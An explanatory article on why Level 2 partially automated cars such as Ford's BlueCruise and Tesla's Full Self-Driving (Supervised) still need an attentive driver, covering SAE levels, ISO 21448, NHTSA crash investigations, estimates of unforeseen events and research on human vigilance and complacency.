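# Why partially automated cars still need an attentive driver: supervision, unforeseen situations and incapacitated drivers

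## What a partially automated car does and what it leaves to the driver

A partially automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for long stretches while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. Engineers call this partial driving automation, or Level 2. A typical system combines two older features: adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a set distance from the vehicle in front, and lane centring, which keeps the car between the lane markings. Brand names include Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Some systems let drivers take both hands off the wheel, but all of them need drivers to notice what the system misses and take over, even if the car doesn't prompt them.

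The level numbers come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle engineers. The scale runs from 0, where the human does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a human could. The US road safety regulator uses the same scale. Strictly, a level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so one vehicle can have a Level 2 motorway feature and a Level 4 parking feature. The level at any moment depends on which feature is on.

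### Who does which part of the driving

SAE International excludes strategic decisions, such as where to go and when to leave, and divides the rest of driving into six subtasks. Most of these fall under two jobs. The first is controlling steering and speed from moment to moment. The second is detecting and responding to hazards, which means spotting an object or event, working out what it is, and reacting in time. A further job, the fallback, arises only when something breaks or conditions no longer suit the car. A person or the system must then either continue driving or bring the car to a stable stop.

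| | Steering and speed control | Detecting and responding to hazards | Fallback | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (partial automation) | System | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver | Supervises throughout |
| Level 3 (conditional automation) | System | System | User, usually after a takeover request | Need not watch the road, but must be able to take over |
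| Level 4 (high automation) | System | System | System | Passenger |

Level 2 differs from the levels above it in the column on hazards. A Level 2 system detects only what it needs for steering and speed control, such as the car in front, and the driver has to watch for everything else. SAE International uses the word "supervise" for the driver's job, which covers watching how the system performs, correcting it when it acts wrongly and doing whatever driving remains. The supervising driver must look at the road often enough to drive competently, but can still glance at signs or adjust the radio, as people do in ordinary cars.

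At Level 3 the user may stop watching the road. In an example from SAE International, a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot get past. The system issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user gets ready. The user then steers around the wreckage. Even at Level 3, the user must react to some problems without a request, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side.

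At Level 4 the car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself, so nobody on board needs to be ready to take over. The robotaxi company Waymo runs such cars without human drivers inside mapped areas. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles.

Systems at all three levels work only within an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed them. One domain might be motorways with clearly visible lane lines in fair weather. The limits of a domain can be imprecise. For example, a Level 3 feature that depends on lane lines may continue through a short stretch where they have faded by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead, and issue a takeover request only if the lines stay missing for longer.

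Levels 2 and 3 differ in who is responsible for keeping the system within its domain. A Level 3 system must refuse to start outside its domain and detect when it is about to leave it. At Level 2, SAE International gives the driver the task of deciding when it is appropriate to switch the system on and off. The maker of a Level 2 system may block its use outside the domain, as Ford does for hands-free driving, but the definition of Level 2 does not require this. A driver may therefore be able to keep the system on as fog comes down, without any warning or intervention from the car.

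### Failures that come without a warning

Level 2 cars do give warnings. When Tesla's system can no longer steer, for example, a chime sounds and the instrument panel displays a message that self-driving is aborting. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual for the Model S, instructs the driver to take over the steering immediately at that point, whereas a Level 3 user can expect the car to keep driving for several seconds. The larger difference is that a Level 2 driver cannot count on any warning. *Levels of Automation*, an explainer from the carmakers' American trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, says the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning".

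SAE International explains the distinction with a fire alarm. A person can hear the alarm and react without having been monitoring it. Level 2 requires the driver to keep watch, whereas Level 3 requires the driver to be able to respond to a signal, which is less demanding.

The driver has to supervise because these systems can fail silently, meaning that they drive wrongly without giving a warning. If a camera breaks, the car can detect the fault, display a message and switch the feature off. But if adaptive cruise control loses its proper distance to the car ahead in a bend, no component has broken, so there is no fault to report. The distance shrinks until the driver notices and brakes. SAE International does not count such a lapse as a system failure if it is brief and stems from the design of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature. Under its standard, the feature is working and the driver is expected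 to correct the lapse.

Some of these gaps are deliberate. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes one. The report covers two collisions in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es struck stationary vehicles at highway speed. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the adaptive cruise control in those cars does not slow down for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind.

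The cars also had automatic emergency braking, a separate safety feature. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current versions of that feature to identify a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed at night. This is a known limitation, meaning a situation the manufacturer knows the system handles badly, whether or not the driver does. The NTSB points out that the owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph rule.

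It is tempting to read the level number as a mark for skill, with a Level 3 car a better driver than a Level 2 car. The scale does not work like that. SAE International assigns roles according to the design of the feature and the instructions to the user, however well or badly either performs on the day. The manufacturer determines the level, and no amount of road testing can reveal it. A driver who ignores the road is still the driver, only a negligent one. A Level 3 feature may handle nothing but slow motorway queues, while a Level 2 system may cross a whole city, turning at junctions and stopping at lights. The second is more capable in most everyday senses. It remains Level 2 because its maker leaves hazards and fallback to the human, and a thousand faultless trips would not change that. (These are technical roles; the legal duties that go with them are a separate matter.)

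### BlueCruise and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in late 2026

Ford's BlueCruise, launched in 2021, has two modes. Hands-free mode works only in what Ford calls Blue Zones, which are Ford-approved highways that have entrance and exit ramps and for which the car holds detailed maps. They cover more than 130,000 miles of road in North America, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Ford Says Hands-Free Driving Is Up 88%*. Elsewhere the driver can use hands-required mode, which steers and controls speed in the same way but alerts the driver if their hands leave the wheel. Both modes need visible markings on each side of the lane. In version 1.0, which the NTSB examined, hands-free mode works up to 80 mph (129 km/h), and the car switches to hands-required mode if the driver accelerates past that speed. In both modes, a camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking.

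Ford has since extended the system. Version 1.2 added hands-free lane changes in 2022, and version 1.4, from 2024, stays engaged eight times longer than the first version did, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Version 1.5, which Ford scheduled for three 2026 SUVs, adds automatic lane changes. BlueCruise still steers along a road but does not navigate a route. The driver has to handle merges, interchanges and splits, according to Levin in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*. A second generation, due in 2027 on an electric pickup called the Fathom, should handle these from on-ramp to off-ramp under the driver's supervision.

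Tesla's system already goes much further. The driver can start it in a parking space, and it will pull out, follow the route through residential streets, junctions, roundabouts and motorways, change lanes without asking for confirmation, and park at the destination. It relies mainly on cameras around the car. It works on most roads, and the driver can let go of the wheel but must keep their hands free to take it.

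Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, another chapter of the manual, lists situations in which the driver may have to step in, including turns across fast traffic, narrow roads with oncoming cars, debris, construction zones and cargo sticking out of other vehicles. Tesla adds that the list covers only a fraction of the possibilities, and that the car can "suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal". A swerve on an ordinary road is harder to guard against than trouble at a construction zone, because the driver can't tell in advance where it will happen.

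The system is Level 2, as the technology site TechSpot notes, and the driver is responsible for the car at all times. The name "Full Self-Driving" suggests otherwise. In October 2026 Germany's transport ministry called it misleading because the system does not take over the full driving task. Tesla now sells the product in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving but has kept the old name in the United States, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

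Neither product is niche any more. Ford says drivers have covered more than 1 billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise across North America and 18 European countries, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported on 3 December in *‘The price is really the point’*. There were 1.22 million equipped vehicles in January, when Mixon (2026) published Ford's figures for the previous year in *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge*. More than 60% of BlueCruise trips in 2025 lasted under 20 minutes, so people use it for commuting at least as much as for holidays.

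Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving for the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, points out that the count includes outright purchases from earlier years if the car is still active. The count therefore measures how many cars have the system and is weak evidence of how often drivers turn it on.

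### An ordinary trip

On a commute in a Tesla with the system on from door to door, the driver's tasks begin before the car moves. The driver makes sure that the cameras are clean and that there is no bike rack on the back, because Tesla tells owners not to use the system with anything attached to the rear. The driver also fastens the seat belt, enters the destination and touches the start button. As the car backs out of the driveway, the driver watches for children and cyclists on the pavement.

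A van reverses out of a drive on the residential street and stops halfway across the lane. The system should slow down and steer around it if there is room. The driver has to judge whether the car has responded to the van and whether the gap is wide enough. The car will normally stop at the stop sign on the corner, but Tesla makes the driver responsible for deciding whether to stop or go, and warns against predicting what the system will do at a junction.

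Next, the car reaches the slip road. Tesla lists merging into fast, heavy traffic among the situations that may need intervention, so the driver checks the mirrors and picks out a gap, just as in an ordinary car, then compares it with the gap the car is heading for. In a Ford with BlueCruise, the driver would have made all the turns so far, would also do the merge, and could let go of the wheel only once the car had settled into its lane in a Blue Zone.

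The motorway is the easy part of the journey, but the driver still has work to do. The driver is responsible for the speed, whatever maximum the system has set. When the Tesla begins a lane change by itself, the driver checks the blind spot. Flicking the indicator back may not cancel the lane change, so a driver who doesn't want it has to turn the wheel. A strip of torn tyre lies in the lane ahead, and the driver has a second or two to decide whether the car is going to avoid it. A few miles on, low sun shines straight into the front cameras. If the system can no longer steer, the chime sounds and the driver takes the wheel at once. This is the only time in the journey that the car signals the driver to take over. If the glare only makes the cameras perform worse, there may be no chime, and the driver has to notice from the car's behaviour that something is wrong.

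After leaving the motorway, the car encounters junctions and pedestrians again. At the office, it looks for a parking space and turns into one. The driver watches the bumpers and the people walking between the rows, ready to brake, until the car shifts into Park.

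## Unknown unknowns: situations nobody planned for

In automated driving, an unknown unknown is a hazardous situation that the developers did not foresee, so no design, test or warning covers it. Tesla concedes that its list of limitations covers only a fraction of the possibilities. The same is true of every other maker's list, because almost anyone or anything can appear on a public road, and engineers cannot foresee it all.

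Volvo's engineers discovered an unforeseen problem with kangaroos in Australia. They had developed their large-animal detection in Sweden, where the large animals are moose and deer, and the software used the ground as a reference for judging distance. A kangaroo in mid-hop therefore looked further away than it was, then suddenly closer when it landed. Volvo's Australian staff described the problem in 2017. Once the engineers had noticed it, it was a known limitation that they could try to fix or at least mention in the manual.

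A rare event can still be foreseen. A light aircraft landing on a motorway is very rare, but anyone can imagine it, and a developer can decide beforehand whether the car should handle it or leave it to the driver. A car can also check itself for component faults, such as a dead camera or a broken wire. But manuals, tests and self-checks cover only problems that somebody has already thought of.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

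The car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, including programming errors. A separate standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022 as *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. It applies to driver assistance as well as to higher levels of automation.

An analysis under ISO 21448 traces a chain of causes. A triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes a functional insufficiency, such as a camera that cannot pick out a grey car against the glare. The car then behaves hazardously, for example by failing to brake. Harm follows if somebody is in the way and nobody regains control in time. The insufficiency may lie in the performance of a sensor or algorithm, or in the specification, which may omit what the car should do when there is a herd of sheep on the road.

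Engineers then sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: for Ford, a stationary vehicle ahead at more than 65 mph | Area 1: a dry motorway with fresh lane markings |
| Unknown | Area 3: a hopping kangaroo, before Volvo's tests | Area 4: a strange vehicle that nobody tested and that the car happens to pass safely |

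Developers try to enlarge area 1 by shrinking areas 2 and 3. For area 2, they can improve the sensors, restrict the operational design domain or hand the task to the driver, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Area 3 is harder because they don't know which scenarios it contains. They search for them with long drives on public roads, randomly generated simulations and deliberately odd combinations of conditions, and keep watching for surprises after the cars are on sale. Each scenario they discover moves from area 3 to area 2, and they can then work on it.

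ISO 21448 requires the developer to argue that the remaining risk in area 3 is low enough, measured against a criterion chosen beforehand. It does not require area 3 to be empty, because nobody could demonstrate that. The argument has to rest on estimates, since the developer cannot inspect scenarios that nobody has thought of.

### Unknown to whom?

"Known" in ISO 21448 means known to the developers, but drivers may not know the same things. Ford chose its 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles, so for Ford it falls in area 2. The owner's manual leaves the rule out, so reading it does not prepare a driver for it. Both Mustangs in the NTSB investigation were travelling at more than 70 mph when they hit stopped cars.

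Drivers would not learn the rule from experience either. A driver whose car has braked smoothly behind a stationary queue at 50 mph would reasonably expect it to do the same at 70, and could drive for months before encountering a stopped car in a fast lane and discovering that this expectation was wrong.

Better manuals would help only up to a point. Koopman notes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that ordinary drivers may struggle to appreciate some limitations even after reading about them. His hypothetical example is a system that recognises traffic lights stacked vertically but not those mounted horizontally. A driver warned only that the car might not detect all traffic lights would not know which ones to look for. Other limits are a matter of degree. A manual may rule out use in fog, but a driver climbing through a mountain pass cannot tell when haze becomes too thick for the cameras.

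Koopman concludes that drivers should have to manage only clear-cut limits, and that the car should enforce the gradual ones. Ford's rule would have been easy to enforce or display, because a car always measures its own speed. Fog is harder, because the car must first detect that its view has worsened.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Low sun and fog are familiar to drivers and to Tesla's engineers. The longest-running US investigation of Full Self-Driving concerns whether the software detects these conditions when they affect its cameras.

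The system relies on cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of that software in October 2024, after four crashes. The count had reached nine by 18 March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. One of the nine crashes killed a person and another injured one, and NHTSA was examining six more incidents that might be related. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of cars with the system at 3,203,754.

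In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

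NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, explains why the agency regards this as more than a weather problem. Glare, fog and airborne dust are relatively common, and the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that the system was impaired or that they had to step in. In one of the letter's 24 requests, the agency asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. In another, it asks Tesla to describe any reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise, which Tesla can do only for conditions it has discovered.

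NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers, after the company asked for more time. The case was then still an engineering analysis, without a recall. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall, and it typically takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On that timetable, NHTSA would decide by about September 2027.

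NHTSA has raised a concern but has not yet found a defect. Its nine cases are all failures, and it has not published how often the software detected glare and warned the driver in time. The crashes therefore show that the software sometimes fails without warning the driver, but not how often. The true number of crashes may well be higher than nine, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

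### Red lights and wrong lanes

A separate investigation concerns errors in routine driving situations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (October 2025) listed 58 incidents among 2,882,566 cars. Fourteen were crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody. Most of the other reports are owners' complaints, so they are still allegations.

In six of the crashes, a Tesla with the system on entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of these cars had first come to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the error was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there. Other drivers reported cars that crossed double yellow lines, turned towards oncoming traffic past wrong-way signs, or went straight on from a lane marked for turning.

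A red light is a known situation. Developers can return to the junction in Joppa, reproduce the error and test a correction, which they cannot do for an event they have never imagined. But the familiar setting does little to protect the driver, because a car waiting properly at a red light shows no sign that it is about to set off. NHTSA is therefore examining whether such unexpected manoeuvres leave the driver any real opportunity to supervise.

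By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports from manufacturers under its crash-reporting order and four media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It had also added errors at railway crossings to the investigation. NHTSA instructed Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately, including when the car had given no proper sign of what it was about to do. In February 2026, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for one set of answers to 9 March. The case was still a preliminary evaluation in early September, with no recall, according to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina.

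### The long tail and the next surprise

Most driving consists of a few kinds of event that recur constantly, such as a car ahead slowing down or a lane bending to the left. There are also a very large number of rare kinds, which engineers call the long tail. A driver may never encounter a particular one, but together they are common enough that a large fleet encounters some of them every day.

A developer cannot count the kinds of event that are missing from its records, but it can estimate how often they will occur. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Let N be the number of events on record and n₁ the number of kinds that appear in the record exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event belongs to an entirely new kind is

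n₁ / N.

An event picked at random from the record would be new to somebody who had seen only the other events if and only if its kind appears nowhere else in the record. There are n₁ such events among N, so the chance of picking one is n₁/N. The next event on the road relates to the full record in almost the same way as the picked event relates to the rest, so n₁/N approximates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. More exactly, if kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of n₁/N is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1) over all kinds, which is the chance of meeting a new kind after N − 1 events.

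Suppose that a developer has logged 5,000 hard events, meaning moments when a test driver had to intervene or the software came close to a mistake. Of the kinds of event in the log, 150 occurred only once, such as a mattress sliding off a roof rack or a mounted police officer waving traffic through a red light. The estimated chance that the next hard event will be of a kind the developer has never recorded is therefore 150/5,000, or 3%. The estimate is the same whether the other 4,850 events fall into 40 kinds or 400.

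More data lowers the chance that the next hard event will be of a new kind, but slowly if the distribution has a heavy tail. Suppose, as another invented example, that the number of kinds seen only once grows with the square root of the number of events. Ten times as much data would then contain about 474 such kinds among 50,000 events, and the chance of a new kind would fall from 3% to just under 1%. The developer would need 50 million hard events to bring it down to 0.03%.

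Tesla argues the opposite from the size of its fleet. In a post that NHTSA quotes in its July letter, the company says its cars cover half a million miles, a lifetime's driving, every 3.5 minutes. It infers that the system can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". A large fleet does find rare events sooner, which is an advantage. But the estimate falls towards zero without reaching it, and a fleet that drives more also meets more of the unforeseen events that remain. Recording an event is also only the first step towards handling it.

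The estimate assumes that future events come from the same distribution as past ones, but new kinds of vehicle, road layout and human behaviour keep appearing. It also depends on how finely the record is sorted. "Object on the road" is one kind, but "mattress on a wet road at night" might be another, and finer sorting produces more singletons. The record also omits events that nobody notices, which can include silent failures. New kinds of event aren't always dangerous, and many belong in area 4 because the car copes with them anyway. A car can also fail at something its developers have seen millions of times, as the red lights in the second NHTSA investigation show.

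### How a neural network can be confident and wrong

Whether a new kind of event causes harm depends partly on how the software handles unfamiliar input. Human drivers usually know when they don't understand what they are seeing, but the neural networks that interpret camera images do not, by default, signal that an input is unfamiliar.

A network might sort objects into cars, road signs and pedestrians, with no option for "none of these". For each image it computes three scores, and a function called softmax turns them into percentages that add up to 100. If the scores are 8, 2 and 1, "car" gets about 99.7%. The percentages depend only on the gaps between the scores and do not measure how closely the image resembles anything in the training data. The network has to label an overturned trailer as a car, a sign or a pedestrian, and one of the three scores may be far above the others by accident.

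For *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence, even though some looked like television static to people. In 2019, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf partly explained this by proving that, for a common type of network, confidence can rise towards 100% as an input moves further away from the training data. Static doesn't resemble a road scene, and these networks were image classifiers rather than complete driving systems. But the results show that a high confidence score doesn't prove that an input resembles the network's training data.

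Fog adds another problem because it removes information from the image. A network that finds no vehicle in a washed-out image may give the same output as for an empty road. In that case, other software has no uncertain detection to check, and the car plans a path through the space where the vehicle is.

Newer systems often use one large network to turn camera images into a planned path, without a separate step that labels objects. They still produce a path for every input, however unfamiliar. Developers can add a check for unfamiliarity, for example by running several networks and seeing whether they disagree, or by training a model of what normal images look like. Such checks help, but they can miss unfamiliar images. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than those photographs.

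### What simulation and reasoning models have changed

Since 2025, developers have become much better at preparing cars for events that their fleets have seldom or never recorded. Older simulators mostly replayed recorded drives with small changes or used scenes built by hand. Generative world models, which learn from video and other sensor data, can produce a new scene from a written description. In February 2026, Waymo presented one, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that creates matching data for cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The demonstrations included an elephant on the road and a tornado.

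With such a tool, a developer who has seen one mattress fall off a car can simulate thousands of variations, such as in rain, at night or with a motorcycle alongside. That shrinks area 2 quickly. It can also shrink area 3 if the developer generates random combinations of unusual conditions and looks for ones that make the simulated car crash. These tests are only as reliable as the physics and behaviour the simulator has learned. If its artificial dust does not scatter low sunlight as real dust does, the car may pass a simulated test that it would fail on the road.

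Reasoning models are meant to improve the car's response instead. They build on networks trained on large amounts of text and images, so they have some knowledge beyond driving. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from October 2025, produces a short explanation of the scene along with its planned path. Nvidia reported that its planning was up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases than that of a comparable model that predicts only the path. Such a model might infer that a mounted police officer's signals override a traffic light, even if no mounted officer appears in its driving data. In ISO 21448 terms, that scenario would move from area 3 to area 4 even though nobody had foreseen it.

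The Good-Turing figure is becoming a poorer guide to danger because a larger share of the events that are new to the record will be harmless in practice. The model's reasoning still depends on sensor data, so if glare hides the car ahead from the sensors, the model will reason as if the road were empty.

### The case for a supervising driver in four premises

The argument for keeping a person on watch in a Level 2 car has four premises:

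1. The system will meet situations that it cannot handle.
2. It cannot reliably detect that it has met one.
3. A human can recognise and handle those situations.
4. The human will be attentive and will act in time.

The first two premises create the need for a supervisor, and according to the other two, the driver can meet that need. The second premise is why the driver has to watch continuously. If a car could always recognise the limits of its ability a few seconds ahead, it could issue a takeover request and let the driver read until then, which is Level 3. The evidence so far bears directly on the first two premises, which concern the machine, while the third and fourth raise questions about people.

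The Level 2 systems on sale in late 2026 will meet situations they cannot handle. Tesla and Ford both acknowledge this, and the two NHTSA investigations provide apparent examples from the road. These situations need not be unforeseen, since a system can also fail by missing a red light.

Failures in unforeseen situations may well be becoming rarer, because fleets gather more data every month and reasoning models cope with more of what is new. These failures justify supervision as long as they remain frequent or severe enough to matter, which could stop being true for a particular system on particular roads. Humans also fail in strange situations, so the existence of failures is not enough to establish whether a car needs a supervisor.

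A stronger objection is that a car can handle a situation safely without understanding it, by slowing down and stopping, as driverless taxis do when they are stuck. But this works only if the car detects that something is wrong, so the argument now depends mainly on the second premise.

**Can the car detect situations it can't handle?** It often can. A blocked camera or a failed sensor triggers a message, and Tesla's cars issue alerts for degraded visibility. The premise is only that detection is unreliable, and the nine crashes in glare, fog and dust support it. Tesla knew about those conditions and had written software to recognise them. Conditions that nobody has thought of should be even harder to detect, because the detector also depends on its training data. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust it used to train and test its "Vision Failsafe" software,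 and how often the software was right or wrong.

One proposed remedy is to add a second type of sensor. Radar works in fog and glare, so a car with both radar and cameras could detect that one of them has failed when they disagree. An internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" has drawn NHTSA's attention for this reason, although its contents are not public. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than information and that cameras alone are safer. But he conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Electrek replies that such radar is now widely available.

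Musk's worry about noise has some basis, since false detections were Ford's reason for the 65 mph rule, but it applies to braking more than to warnings. A car could warn the driver when its sensors disagree, even if the evidence is too weak to justify braking hard. A second sensor would probably have helped in some conditions that obscure a camera's view, but it would not help a car that clearly detects a red light and drives through it.

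Another remedy is to make the detector more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms. Suppose a car meets a situation it can't handle once in 10,000 minutes of driving, or about 200 days of commuting at 50 minutes a day. The detector catches 99% of these situations and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary minutes. Over the 200 days, the driver gets about one justified alarm and 100 false ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more of the real cases. NHTSA has asked Tesla about this trade-off, including any changes that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility and their effect on the rate of missed detections.

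Research on helping the driver does not always solve this problem. In *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting*, Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring (2025) propose a display that guides the driver's eyes to a hazard the car cannot label. They have not yet built or tested a prototype. Their design takes the hazard's position from an "assumed anomaly detection algorithm", so the display cannot point out a hazard that the algorithm misses.

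The second premise therefore holds for current Level 2 cars, though less completely than the phrase "unknown unknowns" suggests. Better sensors and stricter limits can enable a car to recognise fog, and a car that enforced its own operating limits, as Koopman recommends, would spare the driver some judgements that no driver can make well. That leaves the cases in which the software detects nothing unusual. For example, the Teslas that stopped at a red light and then drove on were in surroundings that any test for unfamiliarity would probably have classed as normal.

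## Why people stop paying attention to a system that works well

If a car stops at a red light and then drives on while the light is still red, the driver can prevent a crash only if they are watching at that moment. The case for supervision therefore depends on drivers staying attentive. Psychologists have been studying how people monitor machines since the Second World War, and their findings give little reason to expect that drivers will.

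Attention can fail in four ways. Vigilance declines when a driver who is trying to keep watch gets worse at it over time. Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has worked well so far. A driver who has lost situation awareness no longer knows what is happening around the car, such as a motorcycle coming up on the left. A driver who deliberately misuses the system knows the rule but reads email anyway. All four can occur on one journey, but they need different remedies. Rest restores vigilance, for example, but doesn't correct a driver's excessive trust in the car.

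### Radar operators, plant operators and pilots

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more contacts the longer they were on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published his results in 1948. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once and the participant had to press a key. People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

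A driver has more to look at than someone watching a blank dial, so the driver's attention may not decline at the same rate. Many trips, including most of those with BlueCruise, are also too short for attention to decline much. Complacency is the greater worry on a short commute because it carries over from one day to the next.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that a human monitor is an odd way to make automation safe. The essay draws mainly on chemical plants and aircraft and contains no experiment. Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. One of those parts is watching the automation, and Mackworth had found that people do this poorly after half an hour. Another is taking over when the automation fails. The operator then needs more skill than usual,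 because something has gone wrong, but has had little recent practice.

Bainbridge also described what researchers now call loss of situation awareness. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who responds to an alarm in an automated plant has to act without that preparation. Similarly, a driver who looks up from a phone has only seconds to find out what is in the next lane.

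Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the first experimental evidence of complacency in 1993. They tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and corrected most faults. Participants had to catch the faults it missed. They caught about a third of them when the routine's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

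Other participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every fault whether or not the reliability varied. So the people who missed faults were busy, unlike Mackworth's bored clock-watchers. They had shifted their attention from the automated task, which seemed to need no help, to tasks they had to do themselves, such as managing fuel. A Level 2 driver usually has a phone, which can draw attention away from the road in the same way.

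Researchers often use "misuse" for any over-reliance on automation, including unintentional complacency. The cases Koopman lists are misuse in the narrower sense of deliberately breaking a rule. Some drivers attach an object to the steering wheel to imitate a hand. Others hold a phone above the wheel so that they appear to a camera to be watching the road while they read.

### The thousandth stop sign

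People supervise a system less well the better it works. Koopman illustrates this with a hypothetical car that handles stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every sign or switch the feature off. If it has stopped at 999 signs in a row, hardly any driver will be ready to brake when it fails to stop at the thousandth.

That driver's expectation is reasonable. If the driver starts with no idea how reliable the car is, the chance that the next attempt fails is 1/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures, according to a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the 18th century. After 999 correct stops, that chance is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A driver who keeps a foot over the brake pedal at every sign will almost never need to press it.

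Rarity also makes people miss things they are actively looking for. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

The danger to other road users depends on how often the system fails and on how often the driver misses the failure. Multiplying the two gives the share of stop signs that the car runs. Some invented figures show what can happen:

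| Car fails to stop at | Driver misses | Car runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sign in 10 | 1 failure in 1,000 | 1 sign in 10,000 |
| 1 sign in 1,000 | 1 failure in 2 | 1 sign in 2,000 |
| 1 sign in 100,000 | every failure | 1 sign in 100,000 |

The car in the middle row is 100 times as reliable as the one above it, yet it runs five times as many stop signs. The car in the bottom row is the safest of the three, even though its driver has stopped watching. Nobody has measured these miss rates for real cars, so the table doesn't describe any model on sale. But it does show that improving a system can make it more dangerous until its failures become rare enough to tolerate without a supervisor. Koopman makes the related point that a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because everyone knows that the driver of the second car has to do the stopping.

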